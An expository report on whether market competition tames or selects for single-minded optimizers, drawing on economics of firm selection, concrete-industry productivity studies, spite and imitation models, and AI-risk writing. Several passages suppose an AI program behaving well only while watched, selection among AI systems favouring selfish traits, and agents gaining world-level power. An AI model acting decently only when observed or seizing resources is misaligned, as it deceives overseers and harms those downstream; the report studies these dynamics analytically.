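# Do markets and competitors restrain a single-minded optimizer, or select for one?

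## The question and the terms it needs

An optimizer is an agent, firm or program that chooses its actions by how far they advance some measurable goal. Examples include a profit-maximizing firm and a chess program. An optimizer is single-minded when it values anything else only as a means to that goal. Almost every optimizer depends on rivals, customers, suppliers, laws and shared resources that respond to what it does. In this report, embedding means this dependence on responsive surroundings.

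Social thinkers have argued since the eighteenth century about how markets and competitors shape merchants and firms. Biologists study a related question about organisms. In the early 2000s, writers on the long-term future took up both questions, partly because the answers bear on whether many competing AI systems would restrain one another.

### One agent in three settings

Suppose a program runs a cement works on an island with a limestone quarry and no other inhabitants, and it values only the total tonnage of cement it produces. It will turn the quarry into cement at whatever pace wastes the least stone, and it will dump its slag in the river if that saves effort.

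If the same program runs a cement firm on a mainland with nine others, it needs loans and buyers, and the buyers can go elsewhere. A court can shut its kiln. If the firm loses money for long enough, it will close and produce nothing more, so the program will seek profit in order to keep producing, even though profit isn't its goal.

The last setting has a thousand copies of the program, each with a slightly different goal. One values tonnage but will never pollute a river. One stops valuing more cement after its first million tonnes. Another hardly values cement and instead values the number of works that run its own code. Every year investors copy the programs that earned most onto new sites and shut down those that earned least. After fifty years the population will have changed even if no program in it ever changed its conduct.

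Whether markets and competitors have tamed the program is four separate questions. The first is about intensity, how hard and how consistently the program pursues tonnage. The second is about moral limits, the things it will not do or gives up some gain to avoid doing. The third is about reach, how much cement it gets and how much of the world it controls in getting it. The fourth, which applies to the thousand copies, is which goals remain after fifty years.

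The answers can differ. On the mainland the program may stop dumping slag because builders who hear of it will buy elsewhere. Its conduct has then improved without any change in its moral limits, since it would start again on the first night when nobody could find out. Samuel Ricard described the human version in a handbook of commerce that first appeared in 1704. He wrote that the merchant flees vice or at least looks decent, "for fear of damaging his credit standing". The economist Albert Hirschman quotes the passage in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) and remarks that the bargain includes a bit of hypocrisy. The hypocrisy matters to the people downstream only to the extent that the program can act unseen, and a capable program may be able to hide quite a lot.

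### Less cement, more effort

Surroundings can cut an agent's reach and raise its intensity at the same time. Suppose the quarry holds stone for 100 tonnes of cement, and a works can divert resources into claiming that stone: surveyors, fences, lawyers, night shifts. Count this spending in the cement that the same resources would have produced, and let each works' share of the stone equal its share of the total spending. A works that spends $x$ while its rivals together spend $Y$ then ends up with

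$$100\,\frac{x}{x+Y} - x$$

tonnes. Its best choice of $x$ satisfies $100Y = (x+Y)^2$. When $n$ identical works all do their best against one another, each therefore spends $100(n-1)/n^2$.

| Works at the quarry | Each spends | Each wins | Each keeps | All spend together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 100 | almost 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 90 |

With one rival, the program's effort rises from almost nothing to 25 tonnes' worth, and its net output falls from 100 tonnes to 25. With nine rivals, its net output is 1 tonne. Each of the ten works then spends 9 tonnes, less than the 25 that each of two spends, but nine-tenths of what it wins. So whether ten competitors push harder than two depends on whether one measures effort in tonnes or as a share of winnings. The program was just as single-minded on the island, and it had the same goal. Competition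 raised the effort it spends on that goal, and most of that effort only cancels the effort of others.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum dynamics, in which every participant ends up worse off than under some available alternative. His examples are arms races and a race to colonize space in which all parties use up resources to go faster, though all would rather go slower. In principle the remedy is easy, because everyone gains from an agreement. Two works that agreed to spend nothing would keep 50 tonnes each.

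### How surroundings act on an agent

Surroundings can affect the program in three ways. A constraint removes actions it could otherwise take: if the town has walled off the river, no factory can dump slag there, whatever its goal. A pressure effect is a change that competition causes in how an existing agent behaves, as when a factory that used to close on Sundays stays open because its rival does. A selection effect is a change in the population that occurs because some agents grow or multiply while others shrink or vanish.

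These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose every cement works on a coast runs on Sundays. The kilns may be of a type that nobody can stop and restart within a week, the managers may have given up their day of rest, or the works that closed on Sundays may have gone bankrupt. Researchers can't tell which from a survey of the coast today; they have to follow individual works through time.

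The prospect of selection can also change behavior in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), imagines powers that spend part of their wealth on things worth having for their own sake, such as art and play, competing with powers that put everything into growth. He argues that the art-loving powers would fall behind, and that if they foresaw this they might cut back on art well before anyone overtook them. In that case the pressure effect comes first, and the selection effect may never occur. Bostrom also distinguishes two ways a kind of agent can lose. It can die out, or it can keep its numbers while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. He counts even the milder outcome as a disaster, because of what the lost resources could have been used for.

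The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success. The thousand cement programs meet all three because investors copy whole programs, including their goals. If investors instead drew a new goal at random for every new site, bad earners would still close, so the programs in business would earn somewhat more than the newcomers, but improvements would not accumulate over generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports that philosophers have used a population roughly like this one to argue against Lewontin. Its members inherit nothing from their parents, but the population still moves to a stable equilibrium because some types die sooner than others.

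The same article describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's point that a trait may fail to spread even if parents with the trait tend to have many offspring and, on average, pass it on. This happens if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring resemble them least. A firm that grows by buying others and takes on their habits would be an example. The conditions can also hold without producing any change. If each type does better when it is rare, the population settles at a stable mixture.

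### Slack

How strongly selection and pressure act depends on slack, the room to survive without doing what best serves survival or profit. The works that spares the river can survive on lower profits if it has plenty of slack, but closes if it has none. In *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), an AI Impacts wiki page about existential risk, Katja Grace and her co-authors describe how slack might shrink. Shoppers do not look closely at exact prices, so companies can treat their staff better than they have to. AI tools that compare products precisely could remove that leeway, and many workers would then lose a lot so that shoppers could save very little. Grace and her co-authors add that AI might ease other destructive dynamics, and that it is not obvious which effect is larger.

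The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Studies On Slack* that a period of slack, or weaker competition, may produce the strongest competitor. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve eyes in three steps. Each part of the eye requires 1% more food and is useless without the others. Under perfectly intense competition, an animal with one part always dies, so the species never gets eyes, even though an animal with complete eyes would outcompete everything around it. Weaker competition lets a few animals with partial eyes live long enough to have descendants with more complete ones.

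Beren Millidge takes a less favorable view of slack. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he argued that slack mostly produces drift, and that most directions away from an optimum are bad. In his view, kindness and fairness came out of hard competition because they helped groups of cooperators win.

### Equilibrium and power

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Driving on the left in Britain is an example. The two works each spending 25 tonnes at the quarry are also in equilibrium, although together they use up 50 tonnes.

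An evolutionarily stable strategy meets a stricter test: once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. Write $\pi(a \mid b)$ for the payoff to a player who uses strategy $a$ against strategy $b$. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a strategy $\sigma$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $\mu$, either

$$\pi(\sigma \mid \sigma) > \pi(\mu \mid \sigma),$$

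or those two payoffs are equal and $\pi(\sigma \mid \mu) > \pi(\mu \mid \mu)$. The second clause catches newcomers that do no worse than the locals at first and then prosper when they meet each other. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, and 1 each in every other case. A population that always chooses B is in Nash equilibrium, because a lone A-player still earns 1. It is not evolutionarily stable, since A-players who meet earn 2 and their strategy spreads.

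A stable strategy does not necessarily produce a good result. In the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, two animals contest a resource. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and a Dove retreats from any attack. If the resource is worth 2 points and an injury loses 4, the stable strategy is to play Hawk half the time, which averages 0.5 points per encounter. A population of pure Doves would average 1 point, but Hawks could invade it. The most aggressive strategy does not take over in this example either, because Hawks do badly against other Hawks.

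Power over a market and power over the world also need separate names. A firm has market power when it can influence the price, as the only pharmacy in a mountain village can, instead of having to accept it, as a wheat farmer does. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic could be one too. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. In a multipolar world, several agents hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest, as with rival great powers today.

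The village pharmacy is not a singleton, however high its prices, because it is subject to the courts. The cement program on its island is not one either if a navy can land there. A singleton can contain many agents who compete with one another for different ends, as a liberal state does, so a world with one power at the top may still have plenty of competition lower down.

### Discipline, or the drive to win

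Montesquieu held in the middle of the eighteenth century that commerce and gentle manners go together, mainly because commerce makes manners gentle. Hirschman calls this the *doux-commerce* thesis, after the French for gentle. Ricard's anxious merchant shows the mechanism, since a person who will need other people's business and credit tomorrow cannot risk cheating them today. This works without good motives, as long as customers can leave and someone else is there to serve them.

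The idea recurs in the debate about AI. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligent AI bent on acquisition and finds that competition makes it prey less on humans when they can flee to a rival AI. The novelist David Brin (2026) wants AI systems varied enough to hold each other accountable. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the economist Balazs Szentes, is more guarded. It treats AI systems as goods that firms buy at market prices, which can in principle reward AI that serves efficiency. But the prices reflect only noisy signals of a machine's performance, and they discipline less transparent machines more weakly, which is the same problem as the slag that nobody sees.

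The opposing claim is that competition removes everything except the drive to win. Hirschman traces an older form of it through Marxist and conservative critics to Fred Hirsch. Hirsch argued in 1976 that markets depend on truth, trust and a sense of obligation, all inherited from earlier societies, and that the habit of seeking individual advantage uses them up. Hirschman found that the two camps had almost never answered each other. Fourcade and Healy reviewed later scholarship in *Moral Views of Market Society* and found that both views had lasted.

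Alexander gave the claim its best-known recent form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He argues that when everyone competes for one thing, someone eventually finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else of value, and the rest must do the same or fall behind. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain this process, but he expects technology to weaken all three. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside add in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that natural selection among AIs may lead to selfish traits.

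If Carlsmith is right about one case, the stripping-away argument establishes less about goals than it first appears to. A utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, and a paperclip maximizer can compete in the same way until the end, when one produces welfare and the other paperclips. The struggle may leave both much worse off without favouring either goal. Carlsmith's harder case is the "locust", an agent that values consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and nobody can bargain it out of the waste, because it values the waste itself. Agents that refuse to lie or steal may also be at a disadvantage. The cement program that spares rivers is in that position, but a program that preferred bricks to cement need not be.

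Millidge replies that competition itself produces cooperation, because a group that works together beats individuals who fight. Habits that hold groups together, including anger at cheats, can therefore spread. He says this requires agents to have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who did what, and have something to gain from trade. He concedes that the last condition is least likely to hold for single-minded agents, since an AI devoted to paperclips and another devoted to staplers have far less to offer each other than two people who each want many things.

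## Whether competition makes firms pursue profit harder

Standard economic theory assumes that firms maximize profit. By the late 1940s, studies of how managers set prices and output had given economists reason to doubt this. Some economists answered that managers' motives hardly matter, because a firm that does not maximize profit will eventually fail. On that view, selection alone is enough to fill a competitive market with firms that pursue profit hard. Later evidence fits this view poorly. In the industry where economists have most carefully separated selection from the pressure that competition puts on firms, they found that most of the effect came from pressure.

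### Results without motives

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that nobody can follow an instruction to maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Each possible action has a range of possible profits, and it makes no sense to ask which range is the maximum, since one may have a higher average but also a risk of ruin. However, firms do end each year with an actual profit or loss. Those that keep making losses disappear, and the rest survive whether they calculated well, copied a neighbour or were lucky.

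He illustrates the point with travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any driver changing course.

Alchian also warns against taking long survival as proof of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started at the same time.

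To survive, a firm need only do better than its actual rivals. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. An industry made up entirely of idlers could last indefinitely if nobody less idle entered. The economist Edith Penrose asked what would produce competition if not people looking for profit. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that she had confused the profits firms intend with the profits they realize. That is a good answer about survival, but her question still has some force, because somebody has to notice that the idlers are easy to beat, and chance alone may take a long time to produce someone who does.

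Alchian had required only that a surviving firm make a positive profit. In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that a business whose conduct happens to fit profit maximization will prosper and expand, while one whose conduct does not will lose resources. Economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximized profit. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes him as saying that this assumption "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". A firm that earns 3% when it could earn 9% passes Alchian's test, and it fails Friedman's only if some rival earns more and uses the money to take its customers.

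Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 Yale dissertation, using simple models of an industry in which firms evolve. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter reports that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes the critique as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection of maximizers could occur. Some of these circumstances follow from the general conditions for selection. A profitable firm has to invest its profit in growth, and once large it has to keep behaving in the way that made it profitable when small. The population must also include a maximizer to begin with, because otherwise competition can leave only the best of the flawed rules of thumb that firms already use.

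Winter and his co-author Richard Nelson later pointed to another difficulty, that the ranking of rules can change with the market. A firm built around cheap coal may do best only until firms like it have grown enough to make coal expensive. Winter still accepts that profit maximization can be a reasonable working assumption, but he wants a theory of the firm that explains when it is.

### Selection when prices respond

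Blume and Easley find it largely true that selection favours profit maximizers, but false that a market under selection ends up looking like the textbook equilibrium. Friedman conflates these two claims.

Their model contains workers, who sell inputs and spend what they earn, and capitalists, who each own one firm. Production takes one period. There are no banks and no stock market, so a firm can buy inputs only with money its owner has kept from earlier sales. Each firm follows a rule that turns prices and a budget into a production plan. A maximizer picks the plan that earns the most revenue the budget allows, while other firms may follow almost any rule. All owners foresee prices correctly, and each decides how much to consume and how much to leave in the firm.

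Take two owners, $h$ and $k$. Let $\beta$ be an owner's discount factor, the weight that the owner puts on the next period's enjoyment relative to this period's, and let $R_\tau$ be the revenue from one more unit of money invested in period $\tau$. Blume and Easley prove that if

$$\prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\frac{\beta_k R_{k\tau}}{\beta_h R_{h\tau}} \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

then $k$'s share of all the money invested in firms shrinks towards zero, and so does $k$'s consumption. Nobody expels $k$. Facing a poorer return, $k$ simply has less reason than $h$ to put off consumption, and the difference compounds.

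Part of Friedman's claim is correct. Suppose the owners are equally patient and $h$ is a maximizer that never gets less revenue than $k$ from the same budget, and repeatedly gets more by at least some fixed proportion. Then the condition holds, and $h$ drives $k$ out as long as $k$ does not have increasing returns to investment.

Competition can be slow to select the more profitable firm, and it favors patience as much as efficiency. If two firms start equal and reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, but one gets back 1.10 for every unit invested and the other 1.08, the weaker firm still has 16% as much capital as the stronger after 100 periods. An owner with a discount factor of 0.97 who earns 1.08 will outlast one with a discount factor of 0.94 who earns 1.10, because 0.97 × 1.08 is about 1.05 and 0.94 × 1.10 is about 1.03. The winners are the firms whose invested money grows fastest,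 which depends on how much their owners reinvest as well as how well the firms are run. The powers in Bostrom's scenario that spend nothing on art win in the same way.

The second claim fails because prices move as firms grow. If the economy in the model settled, it would be at the textbook equilibrium, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but it may never settle. For example, suppose a group of brickmakers, all maximizers, can carry money into the next year only by making bricks. A tonne of bricks costs 1 to make, and when they sell $q$ tonnes in total the price is $200/q^2$. In a year when they make 10 tonnes, the price is 2 and they take in 20. The next year they can afford to make 20 tonnes, so the price drops to 0.5 and they take in 10. The year after that they are back at 10 tonnes. In the textbook equilibrium they would make about 14 tonnes every year at a price of 1.

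Blume and Easley construct economies in which every surviving firm maximizes profit. Some of these economies cycle, others move chaotically, and one produces less than its technology allows. A market can therefore work badly even when every firm in it pursues profit intensely.

Banks could help the brickmakers by lending to them in the lean years. But when Blume and Easley add a capital market, the case for selection gets weaker. If all investors judge firms correctly, a non-maximizing firm never gets any money, so there are no such firms for selection to remove. If investors disagree, a badly run firm lasts as long as its backers do, and in some of the examples the investors who are wrong grow richer. The model also assumes that no firm can influence prices. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that where firms have market power, one may outlast maximizers by harming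 them more than it harms itself.

### The quiet life

None of this shows whether an existing firm tries harder when rivals appear. In 1935 the economist John Hicks suggested that the best thing about being a monopolist may be a quiet life. Harvey Leibenstein developed the idea in 1966 under the name X-efficiency. A firm is X-inefficient when it gets less out of its workers, machines and materials than it could. Leibenstein believed that firms facing more competition were more motivated to cut this waste.

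George Stigler objected in 1976 to treating "motivation" as an explanation. A monopolist keeps any pound it saves, so why would it care less about costs than other firms? *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2019) reviews the answers economists have since found. Most start from the fact that owners cannot see everything their managers do. An owner whose firm has rivals can compare the manager's results with theirs, so the manager cannot use bad luck that hit the whole industry as an excuse. Klaus Schmidt added in 1997 that managers who fear bankruptcy have less room to shirk.

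Competition may also make firms pursue profit harder by giving them rivals' customers to win. A monopolist who sells 100 tonnes and cuts costs by 1 per tonne gains 100, while one of ten equal competitors sells 10 tonnes and gains only 10 from the same saving. That difference favours Stigler, but the competitor can also use its lower costs to take business from the other nine. Michael Raith found in 2003 that when firms can enter and leave freely, the prospect of winning business outweighs the smaller scale. This result depends on the model. In Schmidt's model, competition also shrinks the profit that extra effort could protect, which can cancel the added effort prompted by fear of bankruptcy.

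Bloom and Van Reenen (2006), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, directly measured something close to slack. In the summer of 2004, their team telephoned plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracks performance, how demanding its targets are, and how it deals with poor performers. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. At 64 firms, a different interviewer later spoke to a different manager, and the two scores correlated at 0.73. Higher-scoring firms were more productive and more profitable, and fewer of them went bankrupt in the following year. The score is a fair proxy for how hard a firm pursues profit, because most of the practices concern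 how consistently the firm follows up on its own targets.

Scores were higher where imports had a larger share of the market, where the industry's past profit margins were lower, and where managers reported more competitors. The effect on the average firm was modest. Firms with five or more competitors scored about 0.16 points higher than firms with fewer, while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all firms was 1.06 points.

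Competition seems to matter more among the lowest-scoring firms. Of the firms that reported few or no competitors, or that passed the top job to the owner's eldest son, 8.9% scored 2 or less, compared with 2.7% of the rest. That comparison mixes competition with inheritance, so competition accounts for only part of the difference. Bloom and Van Reenen also cannot tell whether competition improved the bad firms or drove them out of business. They found no clear sign that managers in more competitive industries worked longer hours, though they could have worked harder in the same hours.

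### Separating pressure from selection in concrete

Ready-mixed concrete is a good industry for telling the two apart. The concrete starts to harden in the truck, so a plant can serve only nearby building sites, and a single country contains many small, separate markets for almost the same product.

Backus uses US census data from 1982, 1987 and 1992, with about 7,400 observations of concrete plants in some 300 markets. Backus measures competition as the number of plants per square mile, and productivity as the volume of concrete a plant produces from given inputs. An excellent plant may deter rivals and make its market look uncompetitive, so the study uses only the variation in density that comes from local demand for building, as measured by building permits and road budgets. When density rises by one standard deviation, plants produce 3.98% more from the same inputs.

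Weak plants close more often than strong ones, and about a third of all plants disappear in the five years between censuses, so selection does happen in this industry. But it can explain why crowded markets are more productive only if they weed out weak plants more strictly than sparse markets do. Backus tests for this in three ways.

Backus tests whether more productive plants have a larger share of output in crowded markets than in sparse ones, and finds no detectable difference. Another test uses a model in which an owner learns how productive the plant was in one period, then decides whether to keep it open for the next. Any new change in productivity in the next period cannot have affected that decision. Backus can therefore control for the plant's earlier productivity to remove the effect of which plants survived, and estimate how competition affects a given plant's productivity. Of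 the 3.98%, pressure accounts for 3.39 points, selection for 0.34, and shifts in output between plants for 0.25. The selection estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The remaining test, which needs fewer assumptions about how owners decide, compares the effect of competition on plants across the productivity ranking. The effect is about as large near the top as near the bottom. Selection may contribute, but it could not produce this pattern alone, because removing only the worst plants would leave the best plants in a crowded market no better than the best in a sparse one. In the version that *Econometrica* published in 2020, Backus again reports no evidence of greater selection or reallocation in more competitive markets.

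The weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it compares different places. When Backus looks only at changes within the same plant over time, the estimate is of similar size but far too imprecise to be useful. *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, March 2026) helps with this problem by following Japanese concrete plants before and after a cartel collapsed.

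Japanese law lets small concrete firms form cooperatives that set a common price and share out orders. A study of 34 markets on the northern island of Hokkaido tracked how well these arrangements were working, using the cooperatives' annual reports from 1993 to 2004, published in an industry yearbook. It compared plants in 8 markets where the cartel collapsed with plants where it was still holding. Plant productivity rose by 14.3 to 19.0% after a collapse, depending on the statistical method. Cartels tend to break down when firms expect demand to fall, which could distort the comparison, but an estimate that allows for this gives a similar 17%.

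The study follows the same plants before and after a collapse, which makes it possible to separate changes inside plants from changes in which plants remain. The weaker plants improved most and cut the most staff relative to the others, as one would expect if they had more slack. More plants closed after a collapse, but weak plants did not become more likely to close than strong ones.

The table sets the two breakdowns side by side. The Hokkaido figures are for whole markets, and the ranges cover three statistical methods.

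| Source of the productivity gain | Backus: denser US markets | Imahie and colleagues: cartel collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Change inside plants | 3.39% | 9.9 to 14.0% |
| Output moving between plants | 0.25% | −4.0 to 1.8% |
| Selection through exit | 0.34% | −0.4 to 0.3% |
| Entry of new plants | not separated | −1.1 to −0.1% |
| Total | 3.98% | 6.1 to 15.3% |

The Japanese totals are noisy, and only one of the three methods gives a statistically significant gain for the market as a whole. There were only eight collapses, five of them in the same year.

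A more serious doubt is that the productivity gain may partly reflect fuller use of plants rather than harder work. A cartel that shares out orders can leave a plant's mixers and crew idle. Without the cartel, the plant may get more concrete from both even if nobody works harder. When Imahie and colleagues control for how fully plants use their capacity, the gain drops to between 6.4 and 9.2%, and in two of three methods it is no longer significant. They advise caution about this result because a more productive plant will also appear to use its capacity more fully. An adjustment based on the size of truck fleets leaves the original result almost unchanged, but fleet size tracks capacity use only loosely. The gain from harder work could therefore be well below 14%.

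Imahie and colleagues find no detectable fall in productivity when cartels form, though one might expect slack to return if competition had been removing it. They suggest that managers relax only gradually, because they cannot be sure the cartel will last. The data may also be too thin to reveal even a fairly large fall, since only three markets without any cartel were available throughout for comparison.

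Both studies probably find so little selection partly because concrete is hard to transport. Even an excellent plant cannot take over customers a hundred miles away, because the load would set on the road. In industries whose products can be shipped further, the best producers can grow at the expense of the rest. Backus cites an estimate that such shifts made up about a third of average productivity growth in US industries between 1977 and 1987. Another study found that telephone equipment production moved to more productive plants after the AT&T monopoly was broken up. So the result is good evidence that pressure exists, but weaker evidence that selection is unimportant in other industries.

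### Firms that survive without maximizing

Competition does not eliminate all slack, since plants that make the same thing in the same way still differ substantially in productivity. In Backus's data, a concrete plant one standard deviation above the average gets roughly 30% more concrete from the same inputs. An individual plant's advantage fades fairly quickly. The year-to-year correlation in a plant's productivity is 0.77, and if that compounds, about a quarter of the advantage is left after five years. But new gaps keep opening, so the spread remains.

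In other industries, the same firms can remain less productive than their competitors for a long time. Bloom and Van Reenen write that productivity differences between firms are often highly persistent, even within narrowly defined industries. More than half of the variation in their management scores is between firms in the same country and industry, which presumably face much the same competition.

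Family ownership helps to explain how badly run firms stay open. Some families accept a lower return because they like having their name on the factory. In Bloom and Van Reenen's sample, a family was the largest shareholder in about 30% of European firms and 10% of American ones. Family ownership alone did not make management worse, and family firms with an outside chief executive were, if anything, slightly better managed. The badly managed family firms were those that handed control to the eldest son. Families that accept a lower return resemble the stubborn investors in Blume and Easley's model, but they need not be mistaken, since they may know how much money they are giving up.

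Large, professionally run firms also forgo profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, found that chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, even when local customers differ. They estimate that chains would earn more by varying prices between shops. People in the industry mentioned managerial inertia and worries about the brand's image as reasons for uniform pricing. The pattern has exceptions, and Kim and Navarrete (2026) show in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* that uniformity varies from product to product within food categories.

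A small calculation suggests how uniform pricing can survive. Suppose a chain buys an item for 2 and sells it in two towns. At price $p$, the poorer town buys $10 - p$ units and the richer town buys $12 - p$. The most profitable prices are 6 and 7, which earn 16 and 25, or 41 together. If head office sets a price of 6.50 in both towns, the chain earns 40.50. It loses 1.2% of its profit, while shoppers in the poorer town pay 8% more. Moderate errors near the best price cost a firm very little, so rivals gain very little from avoiding them. If separate price lists would take more than 0.50 worth of managers' time, the single price is more profitable. Uniform pricing therefore doesn't prove that firms fail to maximize profit, since an outsider can rarely tell whether a firm is being lazy or sensibly saving effort.

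The evidence suggests that competition makes many firms work harder, and the effect is often largest where there was the most slack. Plenty of firms still fall well short of the maximum. The studies measure output and management routines, so they cannot show whether some of the extra effort went into cutting corners.

They also concern firms run by people, who want other things besides profit. Stigler's objection applies fully to a single-minded optimizer, which does not value a quiet life. Ten competitors could not make the cement program more careful with its stone, though they could make it spend more on fighting for stone. They might also help it if it has to work through managers it cannot fully watch, because it could compare its managers' results with those of a neighboring cement works.

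## Why the best competitor may not be the one that maximizes its own gain

Blume and Easley's proof that selection favours profit maximizers applies only where no firm can influence prices. When two firms share a market, each one's output affects what the other earns, so a firm can get ahead of its rival by reducing the rival's earnings. It can also increase its own profit by making its rival cut back, and an owner or manager who visibly cares about something other than profit can sometimes do this better than one who cares only about profit.

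### Losing less than the rival

Suppose two firms make cement for 30 a tonne and sell it at a price of 120 minus the number of tonnes they produce between them. Each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century economist who first analysed it. If the firms make $q_1$ and $q_2$ tonnes, the first earns

$$\pi_1 = (90 - q_1 - q_2)\,q_1.$$

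Its most profitable output is $(90 - q_2)/2$, so at the Nash equilibrium each firm makes 30 tonnes, sells them at 60 per tonne and earns a profit of 900. If each made 22.5 tonnes, each would earn 1,012.5, but either could then increase its profit by making more. If each makes 45 tonnes, the price falls to 30 and neither makes a profit.

Now one firm goes from 30 tonnes to 45 while the other stays at 30. The price falls to 45. The expanding firm earns 675, down 225, and its rival earns 450, down 450. The move is a mistake in absolute terms, but it puts the firm 225 ahead in relative payoff, meaning an agent's gain measured against its rivals' gains. The biologist William Hamilton wrote in 1970 about this kind of behaviour, known as spite, which harms the one who practises it but harms others more.

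In Schaffer's argument, firms outlast profit maximizers this way, although a spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit. Whether spite helps a firm depends on what decides survival. If investors close whichever firm earned less, the firm at 45 tonnes stays open. If a firm needs to earn only 400 to pay its bills, both survive and the spiteful one has given up 225 for nothing. If a firm needs 500, the rival closes, and the survivor can go on making 45 tonnes as a monopolist that earns 2,025. A patient profit maximizer would also give up the 225 to gain that monopoly, so driving out a rival doesn't by itself show what a firm's owner wants.

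The output that is best for relative payoff comes from subtracting one firm's profit from the other's:

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (90 - q_1 - q_2)(q_1 - q_2).$$

However much the rival makes, the firm's lead is largest when $q_1$ is 45, where it equals $(45 - q_2)^2$. A square is never negative, so a firm that makes 45 tonnes cannot fall behind. But if both firms care only about their lead, both make 45 tonnes, and neither gets a lead or earns any profit.

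Spite depends heavily on population size. Suppose there are 500 towns with two cement firms each, and investors compare all thousand firms. The spiteful firm still beats its neighbour, 675 to 450, but the other 998 firms earn 900 and leave it behind. Schaffer proposed a version of evolutionary stability for small populations, in which a lone deviant must do no better than the average of everyone else. If chance pairs the firms, and there are $N$ of them in all, the output that passes this test is

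$$\frac{90}{3 - \frac{1}{N-1}}.$$

That is 45 tonnes when the two firms are the whole population, 33.75 when the population has four firms, about 31.2 when it has ten, and almost exactly 30 when it has a thousand.

Adding firms to a single market has a different effect, because the spiteful firm then hurts everyone it competes with. With nine firms, each makes 9 tonnes at the Nash equilibrium and earns a profit of 81. If one firm makes 10 tonnes, it loses 1 in profit, while each of the other eight loses 9. Spite sacrifices little profit here, but it can do only limited damage, because the price falls to cost if every firm makes 10 tonnes.

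### Copying the winner

Firms can end up producing 45 tonnes each even if none of them wants to beat the others. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1996) models firms that tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally try something else at random. In the long run, they all produce as if they could not influence the price. Economists call this the Walrasian outcome, and in the example it means 45 tonnes each at a price of 30.

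In the simplest version, each firm copies whichever output earned most in the last period. Starting from the Nash equilibrium, a few small experiments are enough:

| One firm's experiment | It earns | Its rival earns | Each earns once both have copied the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 35 tonnes | 875 | 750 | 700 |
| 35 to 40 tonnes | 600 | 525 | 400 |
| 40 to 45 tonnes | 225 | 200 | 0 |
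| 45 to 50 tonnes | −250 | −225 | 0 |

While the price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more, so the other copies it. Once the price is below cost, the larger seller loses more, so the experiment at 50 tonnes fails. A firm that cuts its output from 30 tonnes to 25 while its rival stays at 30 earns 875 to the rival's 1,050, so it goes back to 30, even though the two together earned more than before the cut.

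*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) gives a short proof of the result. If all the firms produce the same output, one firm's experiment with the Walrasian output is enough to bring the others to it. The market can leave that output only if at least two firms experiment at the same time. So as experiments become rarer, the share of time the market spends at the Walrasian outcome approaches 100%.

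Schipper extends the result to other situations, including the overuse of a shared resource and contests much like the one at the limestone quarry. The two works there each spent 25 tonnes' worth of effort when they calculated their best responses. If they copied each other's successes instead, they would gradually raise their effort to 50 tonnes' worth each and keep nothing.

Copying can also be more profitable than calculating. Schipper has proved that in Cournot markets imitators earn more than firms that choose the most profitable response to what others are doing. In the example, an imitator that has reached 45 tonnes stays there because its own output keeps earning the most. A calculating rival cuts back to 22.5 tonnes, its most profitable response, and earns 506.25, half the imitator's 1,012.5.

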